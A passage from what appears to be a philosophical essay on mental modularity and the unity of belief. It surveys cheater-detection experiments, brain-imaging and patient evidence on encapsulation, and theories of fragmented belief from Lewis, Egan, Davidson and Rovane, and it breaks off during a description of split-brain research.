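With the first rule, 71 per cent of participants chose "tattoo" and "no cassava root", the correct answer. With the second, 75 per cent chose the same two cards, although the other two were now logically correct. Cosmides concluded that people were looking for cheating rather than for violations of the rule as stated.

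### The explanation from relevance

Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task*, explained these figures more simply. The instructions asked whether Big Kiku had got away with cheating anyone, as well as whether he had broken his word. The question about cheating picks out the same two cards under either rule. To answer it, participants only have to know what cheating is and choose the cards that each match half of the description. Some may also have understood the second rule as a promise, since people often take "if A, then B" to imply "if B, then A".

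Sperber and Girotto tested how easy this kind of sorting is by randomly dividing 100 humanities students at the University of Trieste into three groups. One group searched records of internet purchases for a risk of cheating, indicated by an item that the buyer had paid for but not received. Another looked for food items that are not Italian, a category the experimenters had made up. The third looked for gliders and had to work out for themselves that a glider is a flying vehicle without an engine. Sperber and Girotto predicted success in all three groups and report that people find the sorting easy even when the material is artificial. If so, success at spotting cheaters in such problems does not require a mechanism that evolved for it.

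Their broader objection covers the selection task in all its forms. Participants have to understand a rule before they can reason about it, and understanding it makes some cards seem relevant. Many people simply choose those cards. If somebody remarks that every jar with a red lid contains honey, this brings to mind red lids and honey, and a listener who turns over those two cards gets the answer wrong. If a beekeeper says the same thing to a customer who claims to have bought an empty jar with a red lid, it brings to mind a red lid with no honey, and the listener is likely to choose the right cards.

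By manipulating relevance, Sperber and his colleagues got more than half of participants to answer correctly on descriptive rules, which involve no social contract. In another study, Girotto and colleagues got more than 80 per cent to answer wrongly on rules about what people may do, which most participants usually get right. Success on the task is therefore poor evidence of a special system for social contracts.

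Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby argued in 2000 that a well-designed mind would apply its most specialised system first, so a cheater detector would take over from general comprehension. Sperber and Girotto replied that the detector cannot start until the participant has understood the text. They are right about the order, but a cheater detector might still run afterwards, and they do not claim to have shown that none exists. They think the selection task cannot test for one, and recommend that psychologists stop using it. According to *A cheater-detection module*, many researchers outside cognitive psychology cite the module as a key discovery without knowing how much published work disputes it.

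These experiments provide little evidence about encapsulation, whoever is right about cheater detection. Each problem gives participants every fact they need, so a process with access to everything they know would choose the same cards as one with access only to the text.

### A patient who missed cheaters

Brain damage provides different evidence, because it can separate abilities that healthy people always have together. Stone and colleagues studied R.M., who had a bicycle accident in 1974, at age 25. The accident damaged the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, and the front of both temporal lobes, and it cut off the main input to the amygdala on each side. R.M. lost many memories from before the accident, but his intelligence scores were close to average and he volunteered at a hospital five days a week.

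The researchers gave him two kinds of selection problem, social contracts and precautions. One social contract required people who go canoeing to have a clean bunk house, and one precaution required people who work with toxic chemicals to wear a mask. The researchers had tried each problem on 37 people without brain damage, and the analysis included only the problems that at least 65 per cent of that group had solved. This left 18 social contracts and 23 precautions. On average, the problems in the two sets had almost the same number of words and were equally hard for the healthy group.

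| Who took the test | Precautions solved (%) | Social contracts solved (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy group (average) | 71.0 | 69.8 | 1.2 |
| R.M. | 70.0 | 38.9 | 31.1 |
| R.B. | 85.0 | 83.0 | 2.0 |
| B.G. | 100 | 100 | 0 |

R.B. and B.G. had extensive damage in areas overlapping R.M.'s. R.B. had lost more tissue than R.M. but did equally well on both kinds of problem, so the size of the injury does not explain R.M.'s results. Difficulty does not explain them either, since the problems R.M. got wrong were not the ones that healthy people found hard. In the healthy group, the difference between precaution and social contract scores had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, and R.M.'s difference was about 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average. The effect is small in absolute terms, since R.M. solved 7 of the 18 social contracts and would have solved 12 or 13 if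 he had done as well on them as on precautions.

This result is harder to explain by relevance than Cosmides's original findings are. Both kinds of rule concern what people must do, and healthy people found them equally easy, so anyone who explains the result by relevance would have to show why R.M. lost his sense of what mattered for only one kind.

In 2006 Prinz objected that deficits of this sort do not occur in isolation, and R.M. had others. In one test, he had to detect when a character in a story had unintentionally said something awkward or insulting. He agreed with healthy people's answers 80 per cent of the time, while R.B. and B.G. agreed every time. He scored 82 per cent at picking out words about the mind, such as "know" and "imagine", and they scored 97 and 96 per cent. He scored 100 per cent on words about the body.

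R.M. may therefore have missed cheaters because he had a wider problem with understanding people. Recognising cheating requires grasping what each side wanted and agreed to. Ermer, Guerin and colleagues (2006), in *Theory of mind broad and narrow*, found with brain imaging that reasoning about social exchange engages areas that people use to think about other minds, while reasoning about precautions does not. This makes it more plausible that R.M. had lost part of a broad social ability, which would still be specialised, but much less narrowly than a cheater detector.

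Stone and colleagues acknowledge that their finding would be much stronger with a second patient who could detect cheaters but not neglected precautions. They suggest looking for one among people with damage to the medial frontal cortex or anterior cingulate, areas that become active when people expect pain. Even two patients with exactly opposite deficits would not rule out Samuels's alternative, because each might have lost a store of knowledge that a general reasoning system draws on.

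A selective deficit also doesn't show what information the missing system had access to. If a hospital loses its only pharmacist, the surgeons can keep operating while patients stop getting the right drugs, but it doesn't follow that the pharmacist couldn't read the surgeons' notes.

### Finding a corner in an unfamiliar room

Studies of how people find their bearings come closer to testing encapsulation. In a rectangular room, a person facing one corner might see a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. The diagonally opposite corner looks the same, while the other two are mirror images. A disoriented person can therefore use the room's shape to narrow four corners down to two, but needs another clue to choose between them.

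In 1986 Ken Cheng found that disoriented rats often searched for food in the opposite corner as well as the correct one, even when markings distinguished the walls. Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke then tested children between 18 and 24 months old. Each child watched an adult hide a toy in a corner of a small rectangular room, and the adult then turned the child round, eyes covered, until disoriented. When all the walls were white, the children searched the two matching corners about equally. They still did when one wall was blue, although the blue wall showed which corner was right. Adults went to the correct corner when one wall was blue.

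Hermer and Spelke reported in 1996 that the children could detect and remember features like these and use them for other purposes. If so, the information about the blue wall was in the child's mind, but the process that chose a corner did not use it. This is encapsulation, and these results demonstrate it better than anything in the selection task.

In 1999 Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson proposed that adults use language to combine the colour with the shape, and tested this by keeping the language system busy. Adults had to shadow a recording, repeating the words as they heard them, while they searched for an object in the room with one coloured wall. They behaved like the toddlers and searched both corners that matched in shape. Adults who instead copied a rhythm by clapping could still use the colour. Carruthers relied on this study for his theory that language joins the thoughts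 of different modules.

Later experiments did not support that conclusion. In 2008 Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe found that adults who were shadowing speech could use the coloured wall if they had explicit instructions about the task. A spatial task with no words also interfered with the use of colour at least as much as shadowing did. This suggests that shadowing interfered by taking up attention or by keeping people from noticing what they would need to remember, rather than by blocking the only system able to combine colour with shape.

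The evidence for encapsulation in young children has also weakened. Amy Learmonth, Newcombe and their colleagues repeated the test in a room with four times the floor area, and young children used the coloured wall. Monkeys and fish, which have no language, can also combine the shape of an enclosure with its coloured features. An encapsulated process should ignore colour in a large room as well as in a small one. The results fit better with a process that can use colour but weights it differently in different conditions, perhaps because a distant wall is a more reliable guide to direction than a nearby one.

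### Shared parts and general ability

People who do well on tests of vocabulary also tend to do well on tests of memory, arithmetic and spatial reasoning. Psychologists have repeatedly found these positive correlations since Charles Spearman described them in 1904, and many explain them by a general ability that contributes to every task. If the mind consisted of wholly separate modules, one might expect someone's skill at one task to be unrelated to their skill at another.

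Rabaglia, Marcus and Lane (2011), in *What can individual differences tell us about the specialization of function?*, looked for an explanation of the correlations that is compatible with modular theories. Using a meta-analysis and computer simulations, they concluded that the correlations come largely from overlap between the brain areas that different tasks use.

A simple calculation shows how overlap can have this effect. Suppose that each task uses ten brain components, that a person's score is the sum of the components' quality, and that the quality of each component varies between people by the same amount and independently of the rest. The correlation between two tasks is then the number of components they share, divided by ten. Two tasks with three components in common would correlate at 0.3, even though no component does any general reasoning.

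Carruthers had already said that distinct modules may share parts and still be damaged selectively. An injury could break some of the links in one system without destroying any component it shares with others. Positive correlations are therefore compatible with a patient like R.M., but they count against the view that modules share no parts.

They don't bear directly on encapsulation, because Goel and Grafman's distinction between sharing machinery and sharing information applies here too. Two modules could use the same short-term memory at different times without either one having access to the other's conclusions.

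### Networks in the healthy brain

Brain imaging lets researchers look for specialisation without relying on cases of brain damage. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. Researchers compare two tasks that differ in one respect, find the areas that respond more to one of them, and measure how those areas respond to other tasks.

| Network | Main location | A typical comparison that reveals it |
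|---|---|---|
| Language | Frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left | Reading sentences against reading strings of made-up words |
| Reasoning about minds | Where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and along the midline | Stories about false beliefs against stories about outdated photographs |
| Intuitive physics | Parietal and frontal lobes | Judging which way a tower of blocks would fall against judging its colours |
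| Multiple demand | Parietal and frontal lobes on both sides | A hard version of a task against an easy version |

The multiple-demand network looks least like a module, since it responds to difficult tasks of many kinds, including arithmetic and remembering locations. It may be a source of the overlap in Rabaglia, Marcus and Lane's explanation.

The language network is much more selective. In *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape of the human brain* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Anna Ivanova and Tamar Regev review evidence that it responds to speech, writing and sign language, but hardly at all to arithmetic, music or other demanding tasks that do not involve language. In another 2024 review, *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson add evidence that some people with severe aphasia, who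 have lost most of their ability to use language, can still do arithmetic, solve logical problems and work out what other people believe.

These findings are some evidence against Carruthers's proposal that sentences of inner speech combine thoughts from different modules. If they did, losing language should badly damage any reasoning that crosses subjects. The evidence is not decisive, because a test of logic or of beliefs may stay mostly within one subject. A stronger test would present patients who have severe aphasia with wordless problems that, like Ana's, depend on several subjects at once.

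Physical reasoning is harder to assign to one network. Kanwisher (2025), a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, summarised several years of fMRI studies on a proposed "mental physics engine" that simulates what objects will do next. Certain parietal and frontal regions respond more when people judge physical properties than when they judge visual ones, and more to physical events than to social ones. Activity patterns there also carry information about how heavy an object is and whether a pile is stable.

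These regions lie in the same lobes as the multiple-demand network, so they might respond to physics only because physics problems are hard. In a preregistered study, *Intuitive physical and domain-general reasoning are dissociable in the human brain*, Pramod, Hutchinson and Kanwisher (2025) scanned 20 people to measure how much the two networks overlap and concluded that they are distinct.

However, Fischer and Mahon (2022), in *What tool representation, intuitive physics, and action have in common*, point out that an overlapping set of parietal and frontal regions responds when people make physical inferences, when they see or handle objects such as tools, and when they plan actions. The network may therefore be distinct from general problem solving but serve anything that involves acting on objects, not only physical inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor's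 kind of neural specialisation requires circuitry that serves one system alone, which is a stricter condition than responding more to one kind of task than to another.

Even a network that responded to only one subject could have access to facts about other subjects. For example, the network for reasoning about minds might respond only to stories about people, but use a fact about train times to work out that a character is lying. A scan that averages activity over seconds can show which areas are most active while someone answers a question, but it can't show which of the person's beliefs affected the answer.

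### Exchange between physics and psychology

Intuitive physics and reasoning about minds are a useful pair for studying this kind of access because there is strong evidence that they are separate, and ordinary life constantly requires both. *Naive psychology depends on naive physics* (Liu, Outa and Karakose-Akbiyik, 2024) first presents this evidence. Infants have different expectations about people and objects, and different brain areas process the two. Autistic people often have more difficulty reasoning about minds, while people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, tend to have more difficulty with intuitive physics.

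They then argue that the two systems could not work in isolation. Someone who sees a woman shuffle across a frozen lake infers that she wants to reach the other side and is nervous, but her steps are evidence of nervousness only because ice is slippery. Their paper describes four ways information might move between the systems.

| Hypothesis | What reasoning about minds can use |
|---|---|
| Modularity | Nothing from the physics system; a later process combines their separate results |
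| Proprietary physics | A small store of physical knowledge of its own |
| Output exchange | The physics system's finished conclusions |
| Full integration | Its conclusions and also the intermediate steps that led to them |

On the first hypothesis, the system for reasoning about minds would have to judge the woman's mood from her steps without information about the ice. On the second, it could contain a simple principle that people move carefully on slippery surfaces. On the third, it could receive the conclusion that she is likely to fall. On the fourth, it could also query the physics system about how likely she would be to fall if she walked faster.

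Liu and colleagues favour full integration. They cite experiments in which ten-month-old infants inferred how much someone valued a goal from the effort they made to reach it. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which areas for physical reasoning carried information about people's movements. Finally, they note that autistic people and people with Williams syndrome can usually judge what someone intends or can see, so both groups keep some of the knowledge that each system would need from the other.

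This is good evidence against the first hypothesis, but it does not clearly favour the fourth over the second. An infant who understands that climbing takes effort might be using a small store of physical knowledge inside the system for reasoning about minds. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Outa and Akbıyık argue that the evidence from infants, brain scans and patients establishes domain specificity but not encapsulation. *How physical information is used to make sense of the psychological world* (Liu, Karakose-Akbiyik and colleagues, 2026) defends a similar view, that people understand one another using two distinct systems that interact.

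Their 2024 paper proposes two experiments that could distinguish between the hypotheses. If the systems exchange information, people who are better at physical reasoning should also be better at judging how hard somebody is trying or what they can see, but no better at recognising an emotion from a face, which does not depend on physics. The other experiment would compare how quickly people make judgements. If the systems are sealed and a later process combines their results, judgements that need both should take longer than judgements that need only one. If the systems are fully integrated, both kinds should take about as long.

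Either result would concern only two subjects that are connected in almost everything people do. Natural selection or early learning could have created a permanent channel between them. Isotropy requires more than such a channel, because it extends to subjects that nobody had reason to connect in advance.

### A direct test of isotropy

A direct test needs a process that looks specialised, a fact from an unrelated subject, and a link between them that nobody points out. Detecting cheaters could serve as the process:

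1. Over a week, participants learn sixty facts about an invented island. Half of them learn that the fuel tanker did not call in March. The other half learn instead that the mail boat did not.
2. Some days later, in what seems to be a different study, everyone reads that Tom, who lives on the island, borrowed a neighbour's car in March. He promised to fill the tank, and returned it empty. They say whether he cheated her.
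3. The experimenter reminds them of the fact about the tanker or the mail boat, and they answer again.
4. Everyone takes a memory test on the sixty facts.

The two groups differ by one fact, as in the changes to Ana's case. The people who learned about the tanker have a reason to excuse Tom, since there may have been no fuel to buy. Their answers could follow one of three patterns.

| Before the reminder | After the reminder | Likely explanation |
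|---|---|---|
| They excuse Tom | They excuse Tom | The process had access to the fact and used it |
| They blame Tom | They excuse Tom | The process had access to the fact but did not use it |
| They blame Tom | They blame Tom, though they remember the fact and agree that it matters | The process is closed to the fact |

Only the last pattern resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion. The second resembles the cab problem, where people overlook a fact they could have used. Without a reminder and a memory test, an experimenter could mistake forgetfulness or inattention for encapsulation.

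However, a sealed cheater detector might return the verdict "cheat" in every case, and another process might then overrule it. People would then excuse Tom even though the detector had never used the fact about the tanker. The comparison of speeds that Liu and colleagues propose could help here, because overruling should take extra time. A separate measure of suspicion, such as whether participants would lend Tom something, might also reveal an initial verdict that they corrected in their considered answer.

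The result for fuel would not show what happens with other facts. An experimenter would have to repeat the study with facts about many subjects, such as medicine, weather, religious customs or the rules of a sport, and should choose the subjects at random so that no one's theory determines which links are tested. If the process were closed to a tenth of all subjects, the chance that thirty random choices would all miss that tenth would be 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. Thirty successes would therefore be good evidence that the process is open to most of what people know. They could not rule out a closed area much smaller than a tenth, so the experiment could support isotropy as a general tendency but not as a claim about every belief.

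## Divided belief within one person

A person could be open to facts about almost every subject and still hold contradictory beliefs. John Morton questioned the integrity of his own beliefs in this way in 1985. He accepted isotropy, and remarked that having read Fodor's book could conceivably affect what somebody chose for lunch. But he denied that people's beliefs are Quinean in practice. He saw no reason to suppose that someone who settles one belief consults every other directly relevant belief. He also cited a 1983 experiment by Bekerian and Bowers, in which retrieval conditions influenced which of two contradictory beliefs people recalled.

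If Morton is right, ordinary people are a problem for the claim that one mind must form its beliefs holistically, since each person counts as one believer. Either the claim is false, or "holistically" has to allow for a good deal of division, and then its defender has to explain what makes a divided person one believer rather than several.

### Two maps of Princeton

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the American philosopher David Lewis used himself as an example. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three.

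Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, fills in how someone with these beliefs might behave.

| Where Lewis is | Where he points when asked for north | The map he is using |
|---|---|---|
| On Nassau Street | At right angles to the street | Street and railway both run east–west |
| On the train | Along the tracks | Street and railway both run north–south |

In both places he walks at right angles to the street or the tracks to get from one to the other, so he uses the belief that they are parallel. Each map is consistent, but the maps contradict each other. Lewis wrote that a body of beliefs like this appears "now as one consistent corpus, now as another". This is fragmentation, the view that one person's beliefs are held in several separate stores, each used in different circumstances. Frank Ramsey had described belief as a map by which we steer, and Seth Yalcin has suggested replacing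 the map with an atlas.

Egan argues that a single inconsistent store of beliefs, though it might seem a simpler explanation, would not account for what Lewis did. No route suits a town whose layout is geometrically impossible, so someone who relied on all three beliefs at once would presumably hesitate or choose directions at random. Lewis instead acted confidently, in two incompatible ways.

A person's beliefs can be fragmented without contradicting each other. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a storm cut off the power. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and tried to turn on the computer, despite knowing that computers need electricity, and felt foolish a moment later. Different fragments can also guide behavior at the same time. In a case that Egan adapts from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, a student plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere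 but terrible advice about their own games. One set of beliefs guides his moves while another guides his advice.

Unlike a module in Fodor's sense, a fragment of a person's beliefs becomes active only in some situations and can contain beliefs about anything. Lewis's two fragments, for example, both included beliefs about the same street. He could also compare them and correct one, whereas people can't correct how the Müller-Lyer lines look to them, even when they know the lines are equal in length.

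### Information for one purpose and not another

Elga and Rayo (2019) start *Fragmentation and information access* with the "reverse" phone books that computer hackers prized in the early 1980s. These books listed entries by number instead of by name. A reverse phone book contained the same information as an ordinary one, but a hacker with a number could find its owner without reading hundreds of pages.

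Human memory has the same feature. In one of their examples, Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden who lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he cannot say. Ordinary talk of belief does not describe Jack well. If he believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he does not, he should be able to answer neither.

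Elga and Rayo therefore describe a person's state of mind with an access table, in which each row pairs a situation with the information available in it. The rows are not meant to correspond to modules or other parts of the brain. An alien could have the same table as Jack but a completely different brain. Their later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), represents a single state of mind as a family of credence functions, each of which assigns degrees of confidence to claims and applies in one kind of choice.

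Access tables show that whether a fact can affect a belief depends on the task. Jack's information about 23-H can affect what he writes on an envelope addressed to Beatrice Ogden, but not what he calls through her door. On the weakest reading of the holism test, his beliefs are still holistic if some prompt would connect the two. Reminders often work, so most people probably meet that condition for most of what they know.

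The tables do not help to count believers, however. A theorist could write one table for both Kelvin and Darwin, with a row for questions put to each man. It would contain conflicting information about the age of the sun, much as Lewis's would about a railway, and nothing in the format would show that it describes two people while Lewis's describes one. Elga and Rayo assume that the rows belong to a single agent, which is reasonable for their purpose but leaves the question of unity open.

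### Why a divided mind might be better designed

Egan argued in 2008 that fragmentation can be an advantage for creatures like us, rather than a defect. His argument depends on a view of belief that psychologists call Spinozan, after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza. On this view, people automatically believe what they see or hear and can reject it only afterwards, with some effort.

If a person's perceptual modules wrote their results directly into her beliefs, she would come to believe that a straight stick standing in a glass of water was bent. If she had a single store of beliefs and kept it consistent, she would then have to adjust the rest. She might conclude that somebody had broken the stick, or that her memory of handling it was wrong, and these conclusions would lead to others. If her beliefs were in fragments, the error might stay in the fragment that was active while she looked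 at the glass. She might then reach for the stick at the wrong angle without concluding that anyone had broken it.

Quarantine limits the influence of true beliefs as well as false ones. Suppose each new belief bears on thirty others in a unified mind but only six in a fragmented one, and one new belief in twenty is false. For every twenty new beliefs, the fragmented mind avoids 24 mistaken adjustments but misses 456 correct ones. Division therefore helps if mistaken adjustments are far more harmful than missed ones, or if the mind confines beliefs from unreliable sources more tightly than other beliefs. Egan means the second case, since he recommends quarantine for beliefs that a person forms unreliably and cannot help forming.

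The argument also works only if perception produces beliefs without any check. In Fodor's picture, central systems do the checking, so the stick looks bent to the woman but she believes it is straight, and there is no false belief to quarantine. Whether Fodor's picture or the Spinozan one is right is partly an empirical question, and psychologists still dispute the Spinozan one.

A less controversial advantage of fragmentation is that a person can activate only the beliefs she needs at the moment. Egan observes that his beliefs about the streets of Baltimore are no use to him when he is driving in New Brunswick. A mind with limited resources does well if it activates the right fragment for each city, and very badly if it activates the wrong one. Fragmentation is therefore a rough solution to the frame problem, but only for a mind that can already tell which fragment a situation requires.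 When Beth found her dead hens, her memory of the ferry would have been in a fragment that was not active.

### Evidence from memory and misinformation

In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) propose fragmentation as a hypothesis about how memory works, whereas most philosophers who write about it treat it as a way of describing people. They contrast it with the "Web", a single consistent network of all a person's beliefs in which any change can affect the whole, and they connect the Web with Fodor's isotropic and Quinean properties. On their hypothesis, beliefs are held in separate stores that are each internally consistent. A person usually updates one store at a time, and the same belief may have copies in several.

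Part of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's main evidence is a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, in which participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders were stored in the room where the fire began, and the sixth said that there had been none. Ten minutes later, 90 per cent of those who had seen the correction still referred to these materials when answering questions. One person, for example, mentioned burning paint when asked about the toxic fumes. More than 90 per cent could also report the correction accurately. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that participants believed both messages, and that the type of question determined which belief they used.

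Another possible explanation is that people keep using a discredited explanation when they have nothing to put in its place. Johnson and Seifert found that participants relied on the paint much less when the correction gave them another cause for the fire. On this account, people weigh explanations against one another, though badly, which is closer to Fodor's abduction than to two separate stores of belief.

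The "crowd within" effect is harder to explain away. Averaging many people's guesses often gives a better answer than a typical individual's guess, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In 2008 Vul and Pashler looked for the same effect within one person. They asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses had a smaller error than either guess alone.

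If the right answer were 30 and someone guessed 20 and later 36, the errors would be 10 and 6, but the average would be 28, an error of only 2. If she drew on all her information both times and so made the same mistake twice, averaging would not help. According to Vul and Pashler, an immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and a guess three weeks later gave about a third. This gain implies that people used partly different information for each guess or handled it differently. On this measure a person is somewhat like a crowd, but her two guesses have much more in common than the guesses of two people.

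These experiments show that people often fail to use information they have. But the experiments do not show that the information is kept in separate stores, because a person might search one large store and find different parts of it each time. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* draws a similar distinction between fragmentation and another approach to limited access. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say they do not know what evidence could distinguish poor searching from divided storage, but suspect that the truth lies between the Web and full fragmentation.

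Their most testable claims concern how fragments begin and end. They propose that entering a new place starts a new fragment, which would explain why people are more likely to forget what they are carrying when they walk through a doorway. They also propose that when something activates two contradictory fragments at once, the mind merges them and deletes or isolates the weaker belief. They call the merging speculative, but it matters for unity because contradictory beliefs held by two people do not merge when both are thinking about the subject.

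### Norby's case against fragments

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that fragments are not psychologically real and explain nothing. He imagines a person who believes that octopuses have eight legs, that they are not arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus might remind her of the first two beliefs but not the third. The fragmentationist has to place these beliefs in different fragments, although one memory system may store them all. Whether she recalls a belief depends on the presence of a suitable cue, and each memory has its own set of cues.

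His second objection is that the theory is trivial. Fragmentationists say that a person acts on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But Norby thinks that by "active" they can only mean that the fragment's beliefs are guiding what she does. The law then amounts to saying that people act on a belief when they act on it. A weaker version, that anyone with a belief acts on it in some circumstances, is also true of too many states other than belief. If you say that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may go along with the description although I know the tooth is not gold. In that circumstance I act as if it were gold, without believing that it is.

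Elga and Rayo acknowledge the danger and require a table to have few enough rows to reveal a pattern. Bendaña and Mandelbaum have a stronger answer, because they specify when fragments become active and so make predictions that could fail. Norby would reply that the conditions for recall then explain everything, but that is not quite right if fragments exist as groups. If recalling one thing learned in a café made it easier to recall unrelated things learned there, people would be storing beliefs together, because we would have no reason to expect this effect if each memory had its own cue.

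Even if Norby is right about fragments, the holism test still faces this difficulty. His octopus expert has inconsistent beliefs that she does not compare, whether because her store of beliefs is divided or because she lacks a cue. If having one mind required judging every belief against all the others, or reliably using whatever was relevant, she would not have one mind.

### Rational relations among beliefs

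The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that no one could have beliefs without many rational connections among them. If someone claimed to believe that a cat was on the roof but had no beliefs about what cats or roofs are, we would have no reason to take the claim at face value. On this view, no believer can be thoroughly irrational, and irrationality is a failure within a mostly coherent mind.

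In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), Davidson discusses an example from Freud in which a man trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge. On the way home he worries that the branch is sticking out, so he goes back and returns it to the path. He has a reason for each action. But suppose he also judged that, all things considered, the trip back was not worth the trouble, and that he accepts the principle of doing what he judges best. His wish to move the branch is a reason to go back. It also causes him to ignore the principle, though it is not a reason to ignore it.

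Davidson points out that one person's mental state often causes another's without being a reason for it. If I want you to come into my garden, I can grow a beautiful flower there. My desire causes you to want to see the flower, but it is not your reason for coming in. He concludes that irrationality within one person requires a similar division between parts of the mind, with rational relations inside each part and only causal ones between parts. He does not think the parts are small agents, and he allows them to overlap.

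In Davidson's later essay *Deception and Division*, Carlos has failed his driving test twice and knows that the evidence as a whole suggests he will fail again. The thought is so painful that he persuades himself he will pass. Davidson holds that Carlos has separated the requirement to believe what all the available evidence best supports from the rest of his thinking. This requirement is close to the standard Fodor thought belief formation generally meets. Carlos accepts it and usually follows it, but his mind is divided in that he does not apply it here.

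Davidson gives the holism test some support, because he holds that having beliefs requires a degree of holism. But the requirement is loose, and a partitioned mind satisfies it. He also leaves unclear how partitioned a mind can be and still belong to a single believer. Egan raises the same question about fragmentation and doubts that it has an easy answer. A person with one set of beliefs by day and an unconnected set by night might be two agents sharing a body, but there is no obvious point at which a divided person becomes two agents.

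In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), the philosopher Carol Rovane proposes a way to distinguish one divided person from two persons. She ties a person's unity to a commitment to overall rational unity. Someone with this commitment aims to resolve contradictions among her beliefs, accept what they imply, rank her preferences and act on her overall judgement, but she need not succeed. On Rovane's account, a human body does not settle how many persons there are. Two sets of attitudes in one body could be two persons if each had its own commitment to unity and neither had a commitment to unite with the other. Rovane applies the same principle to groups.

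### Being integrated and being answerable

Rovane separates two conditions that people tend to combine when they speak of "one mind." A believer is integrated to the extent that her beliefs actually respond to one another. She is answerable for integration if a contradiction among her beliefs counts as her own failing and gives her a reason to resolve it.

Lewis's beliefs about Princeton were poorly integrated, but he was still answerable for the inconsistency. Once he saw that the street and the tracks could not be parallel if one ran east–west and the other north–south, he could not reasonably keep the conflicting beliefs by attributing one to himself on the train and the other to himself on the street. Darwin and Kelvin, by contrast, could continue to disagree without either contradicting himself, though each had a reason to examine the other's calculation, since disagreement with an expert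 is evidence that one may be wrong. Even a couple who tell each other everything can agree to differ about whether it will rain.

*Fragmentation and the preface paradox* holds that one can accept a consistency requirement on belief without accepting that a person's beliefs form a single unified state. In the paradox, an author believes every claim in her book but writes in the preface that it must contain a mistake. Her caution is sensible, because if the book makes 300 independent claims and each has a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 5 per cent. Her beliefs are jointly inconsistent, and she cannot yet tell which one to give up. She is still answerable for her beliefs, because it is up to her to correct the error if a reader points it out.

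Nobody has a full theory of how to make such corrections. Egan thinks it is usually good to compare the evidence for two conflicting beliefs and drop the one with less support, but very bad to infer everything from the contradiction, as classical logic permits. He doubts that existing theories of rational updating can be applied here, because they assume that a person's beliefs are already unified.

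Answerability explains better than any degree of integration why a divided person can be one believer. But a dog also seems to be one believer, and it probably has no commitment to consistency that anyone could hold it to, so answerability may account for the unity of persons, as Rovane intended, but not of every mind. The explanation also risks the circularity that troubled Fodor's argument, since saying that Lewis had to resolve the contradiction because both beliefs were his assumes that they belonged to one believer. Rovane tries to escape this by starting from the commitment, which a set of attitudes either contains or lacks. But a shared commitment has to be more than two people making the same resolution, and it is difficult to explain the difference without mentioning the subject who makes the commitment.

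### Whether there is a self to unify

In *Modularity and the Social Mind* (2007), the psychologists Robert Kurzban and Athena Aktipis argued that a modular view of the mind implies there is no unitary self. If the mind consists of encapsulated systems, one system can represent something as true while another represents it as false, and neither has to change. They also proposed that some systems have the function of influencing what other people think of us. The representations in these systems need to be plausible, but they need not be accurate or consistent with the rest of the mind. A man who sincerely tells everyone he is a careful driver may still slow down nervously at the junction where he had his last two accidents. On this account, the separate functions of the two systems are enough to explain the contradiction.

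Daniel Dennett reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992), which compares the self to an object's centre of gravity. Physicists use a chair's centre of gravity to predict when the chair will fall over, but nobody could find it by taking the chair apart. Dennett held that the self is likewise an abstraction, defined by the stories a person tells about herself and others tell about her.

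Someone on Fodor's side can accept that there is no inner boss, despite his remark about wanting somebody in charge, and still object that this doesn't solve his problem. Something still has to correct for the apparent size of the moon. Whatever composes Dennett's story needs information about what to include. The system that protects the driver's reputation needs information about the accidents to produce a plausible excuse. Contradictions show that integration sometimes fails, but we can't infer from these failures that nothing integrates information.

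Kurzban and Aktipis also rely on encapsulation, although a year earlier Kurzban and Barrett did not require central modules to be encapsulated. Without encapsulation, the existence of modules does not imply isolated beliefs, and the case against a unified self has to rest on evidence of actual conflict. Such evidence exists, but it is the same evidence of inconsistency that Lewis and Carlos provide, and Davidson and Rovane can accommodate it in one believer. At most, Kurzban and Aktipis establish that no single component is the self, which agrees with Sperber's suggestion that the person corresponds to the whole network.

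### When surgeons divide the brain

In a few patients the division is physical as well as psychological. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres, to stop seizures from spreading. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of space and mainly controls the opposite hand.

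From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues used this arrangement to send information to one hemisphere at a time. While a patient looked at a central dot, they flashed a word or picture to one side, too briefly for the eyes to move. The patient could name it if it appeared on the right. When it appeared on the left, the patient typically reported seeing nothing, but could pick out the matching object by touch with the left hand.

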